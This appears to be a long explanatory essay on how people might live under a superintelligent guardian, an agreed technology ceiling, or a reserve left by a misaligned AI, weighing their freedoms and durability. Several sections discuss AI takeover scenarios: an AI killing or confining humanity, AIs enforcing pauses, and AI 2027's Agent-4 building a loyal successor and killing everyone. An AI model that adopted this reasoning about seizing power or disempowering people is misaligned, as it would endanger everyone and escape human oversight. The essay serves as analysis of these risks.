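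Readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and that humans would be asking to keep something they already had. These are fair objections to the comparison, but Yudkowsky's narrower point was that an AI would not have a reason to keep people alive just because doing so took few resources. He accepted that an AI that wanted to could do it with a tiny share of its resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take more, but still very little.

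People probably could not buy the sunlight either. If the AI could produce more with Earth's sunlight than humans could, it would do better by taking the sunlight than by trading for what humans made with it. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both countries go on existing.

This happened to horses, which could still do useful work after cars arrived but were often no longer worth the cost of their feed. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. People keep the remaining horses because they like them.

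Greenblatt agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky that an AI with no motive to spare people would kill everyone, and that one with the right motive would not. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have the right motive. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but expected it to build its own improved version of them. He compared this with people who want to protect nature but would also like to stop wild animals suffering, and might end up with something very different from nature.

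Christiano replied that ordinary people do not help others in this way. If the creatures hated the plan, people would try something else or leave them alone. Soares doubted it would be so simple, because people's preferences are inconsistent. They could accept a series of changes one at a time and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But after the exchange he thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

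### A little concern is not always a little share

Greenblatt argues that an AI that cared a little about humans would leave them a small share of resources. The objection is that even a billionth of the reachable universe is several galaxies. An AI could prefer a world with humans in it, other things being equal, but still want those galaxies more.

The table compares two ways an AI might care about humans. In the first two rows, it values each human life at a fixed number of stars, and in the last two, it sets aside a fixed share of everything it could reach. The figures are based on 8 billion people and 4 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, with one galaxy lost every three years. Shelters delay the AI by a month, preserving Earth delays it by a year, and uploads use a trillionth of the total.

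| What the AI would give up for humanity | Uploads only (400 million stars) | Everyone in shelters (3 billion stars) | Earth preserved (33 billion stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of a star per person (8 million stars) | No | No | No |
| One star per person (8 billion stars) | Yes | Yes | No |
| A trillionth of everything (400 million stars) | Only just | No | No |
| A billionth of everything (400 billion stars) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

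The AI in the top row would give up eight million stars to save humanity, and it would still let everyone die.

Greenblatt answers that he means the kind of caring in the last two rows, in which an AI gives up a small share of its resources however much it has. He finds this fairly natural, because people often care about more than the final arrangement of matter. Even someone who tries to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. His critics regard this as a human quirk and doubt that a far more capable mind would ignore the difference between one star and a billion.

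Neither side can settle this by argument, because the answer depends on what training produces. Human writing is full of the view that it is wrong to kill people for their property, which supports Greenblatt's case. But an AI that thought hard about its values might ask why it should favour the people who happen to exist over happier beings it could create with the same matter.

If the AI cared slightly about a great many things, it could also run out of resources before it provided for humans. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a later GPT model wondering why it should give humans an Earth when dozens of earlier models could claim one too.

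### Living well on very little

Nesov expects humanity to get a tiny share of the reachable universe and to live well on it. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he estimated about a 20% chance of extinction, about a 2% chance that humans get a significant share, and perhaps a 1% chance of a future that badly distorts what people would have wanted. That leaves about 77% for a reserve of some kind.

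Humans in a reserve might live well because a superintelligence with mature technology would not have to economise on their quality of life. Once it knew how to cure a disease, it could provide the cure using very few resources, mainly matter and computing power. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want what they produce, but a superintelligence would have no use for human labour because it could make anything humans produce better itself.

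A tiny share of the AI's resources could be enormous by present standards. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI would lose a negligible amount by giving humans a whole star in the long run, compared with what it would lose from the initial delay. If eight billion people divided the output of a star like the Sun, each would have more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses today.

The limit would hurt people who wanted to become something much greater. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing, so nobody in the reserve could grow to the level of the strongest AIs. After the stars have burned out, a community with a small store of energy would also have to shrink or end sooner than one with a large store.

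Nesov thinks AIs might improve the odds of getting this far. The first AIs able to do all research without human help might be no more intelligent than the best humans, but they would work faster and could copy themselves. They would have reason to fear a superintelligence that nobody knew how to align, because it might not care about them either. If enough of them gained influence, they could enforce a pause on building anything more capable, possibly for decades. The superintelligence that eventually emerged would then be more likely to share their values, including any slight concern for humans they had learned from human writing.

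Such a pause would be a technology ceiling that AIs imposed on humans and on one another. It depends on alignment being hard even for AIs. If alignment turned out to be easy, they could build a superintelligence that served their own interests right away. This happens in one of the two endings of AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025. An AI called Agent-4 puts 300,000 copies of itself to work at 60 times human speed, and within weeks it has designed a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. A reader of Nesov's essay doubted that AIs would hold back at all, since they might not be particularly attached to their current values.

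### What a reserve might look like

The most generous reserve is a preserved Earth, with the AI's heavy industry elsewhere. This would be an involuntary version of Yudkowsky's Old Earth. The hypothetical town of 9,000 would keep its valley and dam, and daily life might change very little.

In a version that uses fewer of the AI's resources, the AI ruins the planet and houses people in sealed habitats. People would still have local government, but they would lose rivers and the rest of the natural landscape. The habitats might begin as crude shelters and improve later, because Greenblatt expects the AI to be short of time only at the start. Once it had spread to other stars, a comfortable habitat would take only a tiny share of its resources.

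Uploads would take even fewer resources. People who had moved into a simulation could have a river again, and the AI could turn the rest of the planet into machinery. Greenblatt does not count uploading as death if people agree to it, or would agree after thinking it over. But someone whose only alternative was a bare shelter would have little choice. The AI could also store the uploads without running them, and Greenblatt counts anyone it never restarts as dead. He thinks an AI with any motive to run them would do so, because running some of them would take so few resources.

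*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that people computed by a superintelligence could still make their own decisions. The laws of physics carry out everything a person does today, and the person's choices are still their own. The same could be true if a superintelligence computed people faithfully. But a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, could decide to edit someone who became inconvenient, so people's agency would depend heavily on the AI continuing to compute them faithfully.

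Nesov describes an even less generous option, in which the AI lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. AIs would pretend to be human for a while so that the first new children had a society to grow up in.

Other reserves would exist mainly for the keeper's benefit, as in Tegmark's "Zookeeper" or the alien zoo that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. In AI 2027, the AIs kill everyone but keep brain scans in storage and breed humanlike creatures that differ from humans roughly as corgis differ from wolves. The creatures sit in something like an office and enthusiastically approve of whatever the AIs are doing, because Agent-4 still has some drive for human approval. Greenblatt would count this outcome as human extinction.

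### Why the AI would cap technology inside it

An AI that spared people would have to make sure they could not threaten it. Soares argued in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing everyone would be much easier than watching for secret attempts to build a rival superintelligence, especially since clever people would try to fool the monitors. If he is right, the difficulty of monitoring people is a reason for an AI not to leave them a reserve.

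Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied in the comments that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human, and that running them would not take much energy compared with keeping the human alive. The same police could maintain the habitat.

Both arguments can be right at different times. Just after a takeover, the AI might have few robots and many enemies, and killing people could well be easier than watching them. Later, watching them would take almost none of its resources. Greenblatt made a similar distinction when he expected weaker AIs to kill more people. The AI would therefore have the most reason to impose a strict ceiling in its early years, when people might still have working data centres and remember how to use them.

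The ceiling would also limit the resources the AI loses to humans. Nesov's reserve requires few resources only if its residents cannot damage anything outside it. An AI that had set aside a billionth of its resources for humans might reconsider if they repeatedly damaged its factories.

The kind of reserve determines how much the AI would have to forbid. On a preserved Earth, people would have ordinary access to metal, electricity and one another, so the AI would have to restrict chips and probably research, much as the draft treaty would. In a sealed habitat, it could control what came in. Nesov suggests denying uploaded people direct access to the physical world, without altering their minds or stopping them from thinking about rebellion.

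On a preserved Earth, the town would probably lose its 1,000 chips. In a simulation, it might be able to keep them and train any model it liked, as long as the model stayed within the town's share of computing power and could not reach the computer running the simulation. The AI might still forbid such training, since a clever enough model could look for a way out of the simulation.

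## What freedoms would people keep under each arrangement?

None of the people who described these arrangements fully listed what humans could still do under them. Yudkowsky covered property and reproduction under the Sysop, Goertzel listed the nanny's goals, and the draft treaty sets limits on chips and training runs. Forecasts of a reserve omit most of daily life. Many entries in the table are therefore inferences, based on what whoever is in charge would have reason to forbid. The last column assumes a preserved Earth and an AI that cares mainly about its own safety. An AI that imposed a technology ceiling would probably forbid much the same things.

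| Freedom | Sysop | AI nanny | Agreed ceiling | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Free | Mostly free, but under surveillance | Free, except for some AI research | Probably free, but the AI may be listening |
| Movement and exit | Anywhere, but never out of the Sysop's reach | Around the world, but never out of the nanny's reach | As today | Inside the reserve |
| Research | Almost anything, with harmful steps blocked | Whatever the nanny thinks safe | Everything except some work on AI | Nothing that might produce a rival |
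| Reproduction | Allowed if each new person gets a Minimum Living Space | Probably free at first | As today | Free until the reserve fills up |
| Changing one's body or mind | Any change, up to superintelligence | Medical treatment, but no dramatic increase in intelligence | As national law allows | Probably medical treatment, but nothing that threatens the AI |
| Local law | Whatever residents consent to | Whatever does not threaten the nanny's goals | As national law allows | Whatever does not threaten the AI |
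| Settling space | On matter that people own | Where the nanny can follow | Where inspectors can follow | Probably forbidden |
| Amending the limits | No vote | Advice only | Through governments | No vote |

The agreed ceiling would take away the fewest freedoms, and people could amend it themselves, but they would gain only time and some safety. Under the Sysop, people could do far more than anyone can today, but they would have no vote on its rules.

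Some freedoms would shrink over time. If Goertzel's AI nanny ended death and births continued at about 130 million a year, the population would reach about 34 billion after 200 years, and the nanny might well start to discourage large families.

### Five votes in one town

Suppose the hypothetical town of 9,000 holds five votes and decides to ban cars, open a physics laboratory, train its own AI, send settlers to Mars and repeal whatever ceiling it lives under.

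The car ban could be hard to enforce under a Sysop. Councils enforce bans by fining people or towing their cars, which a Sysop that blocked all coercion would prevent. The town could close roads that it owned, or residents could agree to a Sysop skin in which engines do not start. A driver who had not agreed to the skin could still drive on private land. The nanny would probably allow the ban, even though it controls self-driving cars. A treaty on AI has nothing to do with cars, and an AI that had left humans a reserve would have no reason to object.

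The Sysop would let the physics laboratory open but refuse any experiment that endangered other people. The nanny would probably allow a telescope but might stop research into building things atom by atom. Under the treaty, the physicists could study almost anything, though inspectors would monitor any large cluster of AI chips. In a reserve, an AI that did not know enough physics to predict what the laboratory would find might not allow it, because a discovery can lead to a weapon within years. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb less than seven years later.

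Only a Sysop, or perhaps an AI running a simulated reserve, would be likely to let the town train a powerful AI.

Settling Mars would be harder. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, 9,000 people would together own 1.5 millionths of the Solar System. That share would be more than four times the mass of Mars if the Sun is included, but only about 1/160 of the mass of Mars if only the planets are divided. The settlers would therefore have to trade for land, and residents who had turned down their shares to stay on Old Earth would have nothing to trade. A nanny on Earth could not supervise a colony in real time, because a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. It would have to send a copy of itself or keep the settlers at home. The treaty would not forbid the trip, but the states that signed it would want to know which chips were on board. An AI that had claimed everything outside the reserve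 would presumably count Mars as its own.

The town's vote to repeal the ceiling would have no legal force under any of the arrangements. Under the treaty, the town could still campaign for a national government that would withdraw from it, but under the other arrangements it could only try to persuade the AI.

### A kind master is still a master

The table mostly counts what people may do, which fits the idea of freedom as non-interference, where people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Under Pettit's rival idea, non-domination, freedom depends on whether anybody could interfere at will. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit describes people whose welfare depends on someone else's decision and who have no legal or physical means of resisting it. They live under a master even if that person treats them well.

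A guardian AI could watch over a town for 50 years and never stop anyone from doing anything, if the residents happened not to want anything it forbade. They would have freedom as non-interference but not as non-domination, because the guardian could cut off the hospital's electricity at any time, for any reason, and nobody could prevent it or appeal.

The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two examples that make the second test attractive. In one, an empire barely governs a colony, which then wins independence and elects a government that passes more laws. If freedom is non-interference, independence has made the colonists less free. In the other, a slave gradually learns to read a master's moods and so avoids punishment. The slave suffers less interference each year, but it seems odd to call this growing freedom. The town's council could similarly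 learn never to propose anything the nanny disliked, and the nanny would then interfere less and less.

Several philosophers object that non-domination is just another way of saying that people are reliably safe from interference. They might say that if the guardian had a one-in-a-billion chance of ever harming the town, the residents would have all the freedom worth wanting. Republican theorists answer that the aim is to reduce the master's power over people, rather than to find a master who will treat them better.

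Non-domination is not enough by itself, however. Hardly anyone would want to live in a community that regulated every detail of its members' lives, even if everyone had helped to make the rules and nobody could abuse them.

The tests also depend on what makes power "arbitrary". On one account, power is not arbitrary if publicly known rules, procedures or goals reliably control it. A Sysop might meet this standard if its rules were public and reliably bound it. On another account, the people affected must control the power themselves, which would rule out the Sysop however well it behaved. The nanny has explicit goals but also interprets them, so it has trouble meeting even the first standard. The agreed ceiling does best on both, at least in democracies that sign the treaty. People in a country the coalition forced to comply would have more reason to complain.

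People can sometimes remain free while giving somebody power over them. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he acts on her instructions and she can get the keys back tomorrow. A population that voted for an AI nanny would be in a similar position if it could remove the nanny on a day's notice. Goertzel's version might stay in power for 200 years, and unless medicine had advanced a great deal, nobody who had voted for it would still be alive by then.

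### Could domination be worth it?

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if humans were lucky, computers that had taken control might keep them as pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later said that people would want to be the family pet. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) grants that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but argues that this might be acceptable.

The paper starts by comparing a superintelligence to a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who could also interfere in human choices and whom humans could not overthrow. Anyone who thinks domination alone makes a superintelligence undesirable should therefore also hope that God does not exist. Many people would reject that conclusion, so Luck suggests they may not want to be completely free.

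Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, technology has made humans decadent, and they decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI can never act against human interests and lets them do it, while in the second, the AI can act against those interests and stops them. The second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something can still interfere when it is right to do so.

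The example shows that humans should not always get their way, but not that they need a ruler nobody can overrule. The aliens at risk have no vote in a human democracy, but a court with alien judges and the means to enforce its rulings might protect them as well as a superintelligence would. Luck also compares the AI to parents, who have to dominate their children to some extent to care for them, but accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the same way. Luck does not express much confidence that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

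Pettit wondered whether only godlike or machinelike creatures could sustain the kind of republic he described. Perhaps only they would be honest enough, but a republic also needs divided power, limited terms of office, courts and citizens who can remove a government. Goertzel's AI nanny has a limited term and something like a constitution, but none of the other safeguards.

Bales mentions that AIs might supply some of these checks. If several AIs held power and some of them cared about people, they might set up institutions that limited what any AI could do to humans. People would still depend on the AIs to maintain those institutions.

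### Limits that work like gravity

Pettit and Yudkowsky both compare good limits to natural ones, for different reasons. Pettit argues that a state forced to follow its citizens' common interests restricts their choices only as a natural obstacle such as a mountain does, without making anyone their master. Yudkowsky cares more about whether people can understand the limits and plan around them.

*Free to Optimize* takes this idea from the legal principle that courts should follow precedent. Precedent can preserve mistakes, but it also lets people sign contracts and make plans because they know what the law will do. Yudkowsky thought a helpful AI should similarly provide a predictable world in which people could improve their own lives.

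To show how help can take away control, the essay describes an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250 and leaves. Although you seem to have earned nearly all of the money yourself, your work made no difference to the total, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing.

Now suppose the AI gives everybody $1,000,000 without making any prediction. You work as before and end up with $1,999,750. This AI has given you 4,000 times as much money but interfered less with your control over your life, because every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. On this view, a guardian that enforced a few fixed rules would leave people freer than one that quietly arranged for all their plans to succeed.

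Yudkowsky compared the fixed rules to gravity. People know that gravity does not change for individuals, so they do not pray to it to make an exception for their aeroplane. They learn how it works and build the aeroplane accordingly.

A reader objected that the rules people want are much more complicated than gravity. Anything enforcing a ban on abuse, for example, would need the judgement to tell cruelty from surgery or a rough game between friends, and people might end up living inside an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict their decisions because people and judges reason similarly. That reply is reassuring only if the guardian's judgements resemble human ones, and Yudkowsky conceded that gods more intelligent than humans would be harder to predict.

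There is also a difference that predictability cannot remove. Gravity has no option of making an exception, and a guardian normally would.

People's choices might also stay their own in the sense that a superintelligence could carry out their decisions without making them, as physics does. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* defends this view, and *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* adds a way to tell which decisions count. It considers all the ways a person's life might have gone, except those in which a superintelligence rewrote their mind or a swindler manipulated them. What the person would decide in the remaining lives, taken together, is a guide to what they legitimately want.

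This gives a guardian a standard to follow, but it gives people no way to check whether the guardian has followed it. One reader of the essay had a more ordinary worry, that people would defer to the AI so often that they would lose the skill of deciding for themselves. If the council asked the nanny about every bylaw for a century, its members might still vote freely, but their votes might be worthless because they could no longer judge a bylaw themselves.

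A guardian could also change what people want, and then it would have little need to forbid anything. For example, a town whose children had learned from the guardian's robot teachers might never vote to train an AI. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already threaten freedom from unaccountable power, because they can influence people subconsciously and users have little control over them.

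### Which powers would people lose?

Bales distinguishes two easily confused meanings of power: "power-to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, and "power-over", the ability to make someone do what they otherwise would not. Power-over always requires someone who is subject to it, but one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and patients also become able to do more.

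Life under a Sysop could therefore look like both a liberation and a defeat. People's power-to would grow enormously, but the Sysop would have power over all of them. In Bales's terms they would not be incapacitated, since they could build good lives, but they would be dominated in Pettit's sense. They would also be at least partly disenfranchised, because the Sysop would have settled the basic rules of civilisation for them.

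The nanny would make it easier for people to stay healthy and live comfortably, but would reduce their power to invent. This might be a good exchange for most residents of the town, but the physicist who wanted to build things atom by atom might lose the work that gave life its meaning. The agreed ceiling would affect fewer people, mainly AI researchers and their employers, and humans would still have the main say in how civilisation developed.

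Bales imagines a reserve in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The AIs might allow this because they care slightly about people, or because humans have weapons destructive enough to make an attack on Earth too risky. Either way, humans would have no say in what happened to the galaxy. That might be their largest loss, even if nobody noticed it from day to day.

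Bales does not settle whether this amounts to disempowerment. The answer might depend on what the AIs did with the galaxy. If they had moral status and far outnumbered humans, it might even be fair for them to make most of the decisions, though creating them could still be unwise.

An AI might also control people in a reserve less than one would expect. Bales points out that an AI has a reason to control people only if it can benefit from their labour or has something to fear from them. Active domination would be most likely from an AI of intermediate power, since a weaker one could not control people and a much stronger one might not need to. But an AI with goals that cover vast stretches of space and time might treat even slight human interference as a threat. People in a reserve could therefore live under very loose or very strict control, and they would have no way to choose which.

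### Islands and the right to leave

If people disagree about how to live, an obvious solution is to let them form separate communities under a supervisor that does very little. Two writers worked out versions of this idea without a superintelligence in mind.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no single society could be best for everyone. To support this, he listed people including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses. He asked readers to imagine that they could create any world they liked, but that everyone in it could leave for a world of their own. Such a world is stable only if nobody in it would rather be in another one they could imagine.

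The freedom to leave protects people by limiting what a leader can take. Suppose ten islanders catch 100 fish a day, and their leader takes 40. The other nine could catch 90 without the leader, so they would do better to leave. To keep them, the leader can take at most ten fish, which is what the leader's presence adds to the catch. If leaving made the nine worse off by the equivalent of 18 fish a day, they would stay as long as they got 72, and the leader could take 28. If they could not leave at all, the leader could take nearly everything.

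The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which people could join any community that would have them but could not force their own utopia on others. A community could be much stricter than the state around it. He equated the framework with a minimal state, which would settle conflicts between communities and enforce the right to leave. He recognised that children were a difficulty, because they had not chosen their community and might not know about others.

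The blogger Scott Alexander described something similar in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). People who agree on how to live settle an island together and make whatever rules they want. A central government called UniGov stops the islands from attacking one another and deals with problems that spread between them, such as pollution. It also makes sure that children learn about the other islands and that anyone can leave.

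Under either scheme, the town could ban cars, because drivers could move to a town that allowed them. Without a right to leave, 5,000 residents could impose almost anything on the other 4,000, and the supervisor would be protecting small tyrannies. The right also has to be practical, because a driver who can leave only by giving up a house, a job and friends is in the same position as the islanders who lose 18 fish.

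The Sysop fits these schemes best. Its skins resemble Alexander's islands, and people with their own share of the Solar System could afford to move. The nanny AI could also do UniGov's job, though it would add a ban on dangerous technology. An agreed technology ceiling keeps today's countries in place, and people can leave one only if another lets them in. A reserve could contain dozens of towns with different laws, and its residents could move between them as freely as the AI allowed.

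The right to leave would limit the town's power over its residents but not the guardian's power over the town, because nobody could leave the guardian's supervision.

### Living beside greater minds

Yudkowsky saw a problem in the Culture, the utopia in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, that would remain even if a guardian were kind, its rules were fair and everyone could move between communities. Superintelligent Minds run the Culture's largest ships and settlements. Its human citizens are healthy and beautiful, usually live for about 400 years, and can have nearly anything by asking a Mind.

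In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky compared the Culture's citizens to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who fight the White Witch with the help of a great lion, Aslan. Aslan gathers the army and defeats the witch, so the children are barely necessary to the story. The citizens justify their comfortable lives by the Culture's good works in other civilisations, but the Minds could do that work better and faster without them.

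Yudkowsky thought that most people, given the same health, wealth and prospects, would prefer a world in which no greater minds had taken over the role of main character, even if the Minds never interfered. He did not want to prevent such minds for ever. Humans might gradually grow into them, or create new people who by temperament did not mind being overshadowed. For people as they are now, he wanted superintelligences kept "off the local playing field". He also wanted the first superintelligence to lack consciousness if possible, partly so that its makers would not decide for everyone that humanity's turn was over.

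By this standard the Sysop looks worse than it did in the table. It might be as unobtrusive as gravity, but it would let the neighbours become superintelligent, and a resident who stayed human could end up as a spectator. A nanny would stop the neighbours from becoming superintelligent, but it would be a greater mind itself and would do much of the important work. People under an agreed ceiling would have no greater minds around them. Even a reserve might do fairly well if its AI stayed outside and left the residents to solve their own problems, although they would all know that the most important events were happening elsewhere.

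One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that if people can grow into superintelligences, someone will want to do it immediately and could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Holding that person back would restrict their freedom in order to protect other people's sense of purpose. Another reader argued that humans need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors, which is roughly the case for having a guardian.

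### Gatekeeper, god, dictator and zookeeper

Four of the futures in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, as Conn summarises them, show how differently an AI in charge might use its power.

Under the Gatekeeper, people have many robot helpers slightly less intelligent than themselves, and some people merge with machines, but technological progress stalls permanently. The town could ban cars and probably open its laboratory, but it could never train a powerful AI. It would be about as free to make its own laws as it could be under an all-powerful ruler.

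The Benevolent Dictator openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Their approval might make the rules easier to live with, but it doesn't give them any control. The summary doesn't cover what happens to people who disapprove.

The Protector God is almost all-knowing and all-powerful. It makes people as happy as it can while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. People would report very little interference, because they would not notice it. Yudkowsky's example of the $250 applies almost exactly. He wanted to steer his own life, and a Protector God guarantees only that people believe they are steering theirs. Someone who values happiness above control might still choose it over the Dictator.

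The Zookeeper's unhappy humans are no more dominated than people under the Protector God, since both AIs could do anything they liked. They are much worse off because of how the Zookeeper uses its power, and because they know about it. A theory of freedom based only on domination would leave out most of the difference between these two futures.

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, invited the public to choose among all 12 futures. The survey also asked whether people wanted superintelligence at all, who should be in control if it arrived, and whether they wanted life to spread into the cosmos. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published the answers from the first 14,866 respondents. They had chosen to take a survey that accompanied a book about AI, so their preferences are a poor guide to what the wider public wants.

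The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a later poll with a smaller but more useful sample, a national survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. It reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark inferred from the last result that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. This goes too far, because someone can want regulation and still want their country to build it first.

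Neither Nozick's framework nor Alexander's islands could satisfy everyone in that 64%, because people who want to live in a world without superintelligence need everybody else to go without it too. Those arrangements suit preferences that a group can satisfy by itself, as when a few thousand people who dislike cars found a town without them.

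## How long would each arrangement last?

The freedoms people would have under a guardian or in a reserve matter less if the arrangement collapses after 50 years, or if it lasts for ever but the people in it do not survive.

An arrangement can collapse while most of its people survive. The Roman Empire in the west collapsed in the fifth century, but most of its inhabitants went on farming under new rulers. A population can also dwindle while the arrangement stays in perfect order. This would happen in a reserve where the ruling AI never hurts anyone but women have an average of 1.5 children, as in many rich countries today. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its size, so each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. Eight billion people would shrink to 9,000, the size of the hypothetical town, in about 41 generations, or roughly 1,200 years.

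The AI could prevent this by ending ageing or by making it easier to raise children. It could also alter the residents until it was hard to say whether any humans had survived.

The consequences for people if an arrangement ended would depend on the arrangement. If governments repealed an agreed ceiling, people would at least keep their homes, armies and laboratories. People under a Sysop would have relied on one system for all their defences, so its failure could kill them. A reserve might end because its AI stopped caring about people, or because another AI with its own plans for them defeated it.

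### Exact copies and loyal enforcers

Human institutions change because founders die, their successors have different goals, and officials disobey orders. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work humans can, could remove these causes of change. They concluded that institutions run by such AIs could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

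The argument starts with the fact that an AI consists of numbers, which a computer can copy exactly and check for errors, whereas a founder's intentions survive only in documents and other people's heads. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A one-terabyte model has eight trillion bits, so a single copy would pick up about eight million errors. With three copies in different places, a computer can compare them and keep the majority value for each bit. A bit then comes out wrong only if it flips in at least two copies, which leaves about 24 errors. With five copies, there would be one error in about 12,500 checks. This protects against random damage, but not against a saboteur who alters every copy in the same way.

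The philosopher William MacAskill built on this argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. In his example, a dominant world power trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it authority over all military and police machines. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check whether the working versions have drifted from their goals as they learned. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution.

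The comparison also suggests that the reloaded AGI would depend on its successors for nearly everything it knew about the present. Madison's ghost could not rule on a dispute about satellites until somebody had explained satellites, and the way they explained them might determine the ruling. The AGI could investigate for itself, but then it too would be learning, and its goals might drift. Exact copying would also preserve any mistakes in the original goals, which matters because training does not yet give AIs reliable values.

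MacAskill gives other reasons to expect less change. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and the regime would not have had to survive his death. A government that designed its future citizens could make them loyal, so it would not need to spy on them. Once few technologies remained to be discovered, no new invention would upset the balance of power. A world government would have no foreign rivals.

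A technology ceiling could make a regime either more or less stable. It would block inventions that might be used to overthrow the regime, but also inventions that might entrench it, such as uploading. A guardian AI could block the first kind and keep the second for its own use.

An arrangement can also determine what happens after it ends. Finnveden and colleagues count a feature of the future as locked in once people have much less reason to be uncertain about how it will turn out. Goertzel's AI nanny could step down after exactly 200 years and still lock in the future by choosing its successor.

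Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on the blog Cold Takes, that lock-in was one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied on informal notes by Riedel rather than an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of the missing detail.

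A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, made a simpler argument: changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in values and institutions. If those changes slow down after a burst of rapid growth, values and institutions should change more slowly too. This is plausible, but they could still change. Religions have split over doctrine without new technology prompting them, and a society is unlikely to avoid similar disputes for a million years.

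### How small risks add up

Suppose an arrangement has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, no matter how long it has already lasted. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. For a 90% chance of surviving a million years, its annual risk of failure would have to be about one in ten million.

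People living under the arrangement could not confirm such a low risk just by watching. After 200 years without a failure, they could be 95% confident only that the annual risk was below about 1.5%.

The chances are much better if the risk falls over time. MacAskill calls one way this could happen "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Suppose it has a 5% chance of losing power in each period. Because the periods double in length, it has to survive only seven to last 1,000 years and 17 to last a million. If the risk per period also halves each time, the risks from all future periods add up to only 10%, so the government has about a 90% chance of never losing power.

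| Risk of failure | Chance of lasting 200 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 13% | Under 0.01% | Practically none |
| 0.1% every year | 82% | 37% | Practically none |
| 5% per period, with each period twice as long as the last | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| The same, but with the risk also halving each period | 91% | 90% | 90% |

MacAskill gives no failure rates, so the figures are only illustrations. The last row also requires every source of risk to keep shrinking. If an annual risk of even one in a million remained, perhaps because of hostile aliens, the government would have at most a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

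Not every arrangement has to last that long. A treaty meant to give researchers 30 years only has to hold for 30 years. The AI nanny has to last at most 200 years, unless people relaunch it. A Sysop or a reserve would have to last as long as anyone depended on it.

### What could end each arrangement

| Arrangement | Drift in goals | A rival from inside | A rival from outside | Rising cost of humans |
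|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Its values change as it improves itself | A mind that it helped to become superintelligent | An alien AI | Owners' shares become valuable for something else |
| AI nanny | It reinterprets its mandates | A secret laboratory | A state that it never brought under control | A growing population strains its factories |
| Agreed ceiling | Governments change their minds | A secret project in a state that signed | A state that did not sign | States give up more and more income by obeying |
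| Reserve | The AI's concern for humans fades | An AI that the residents build | Another AI that wants Earth | The residents multiply, or the AI finds a better use for Earth |

An imposed ceiling has much the same weaknesses as a reserve, because both depend on the AI in power.

Whether an AI that redesigns itself keeps its goals may depend more on the number of redesigns than on the number of years. If each redesign has a 99.9% chance of preserving its goals, the AI has a 90% chance of keeping them through 100 redesigns and 37% through 1,000. A Sysop would be at particular risk because it would have to keep improving to stay ahead of the minds it guarded. The nanny would change itself much less, but would be slower to adapt to dangers its designers had not foreseen.

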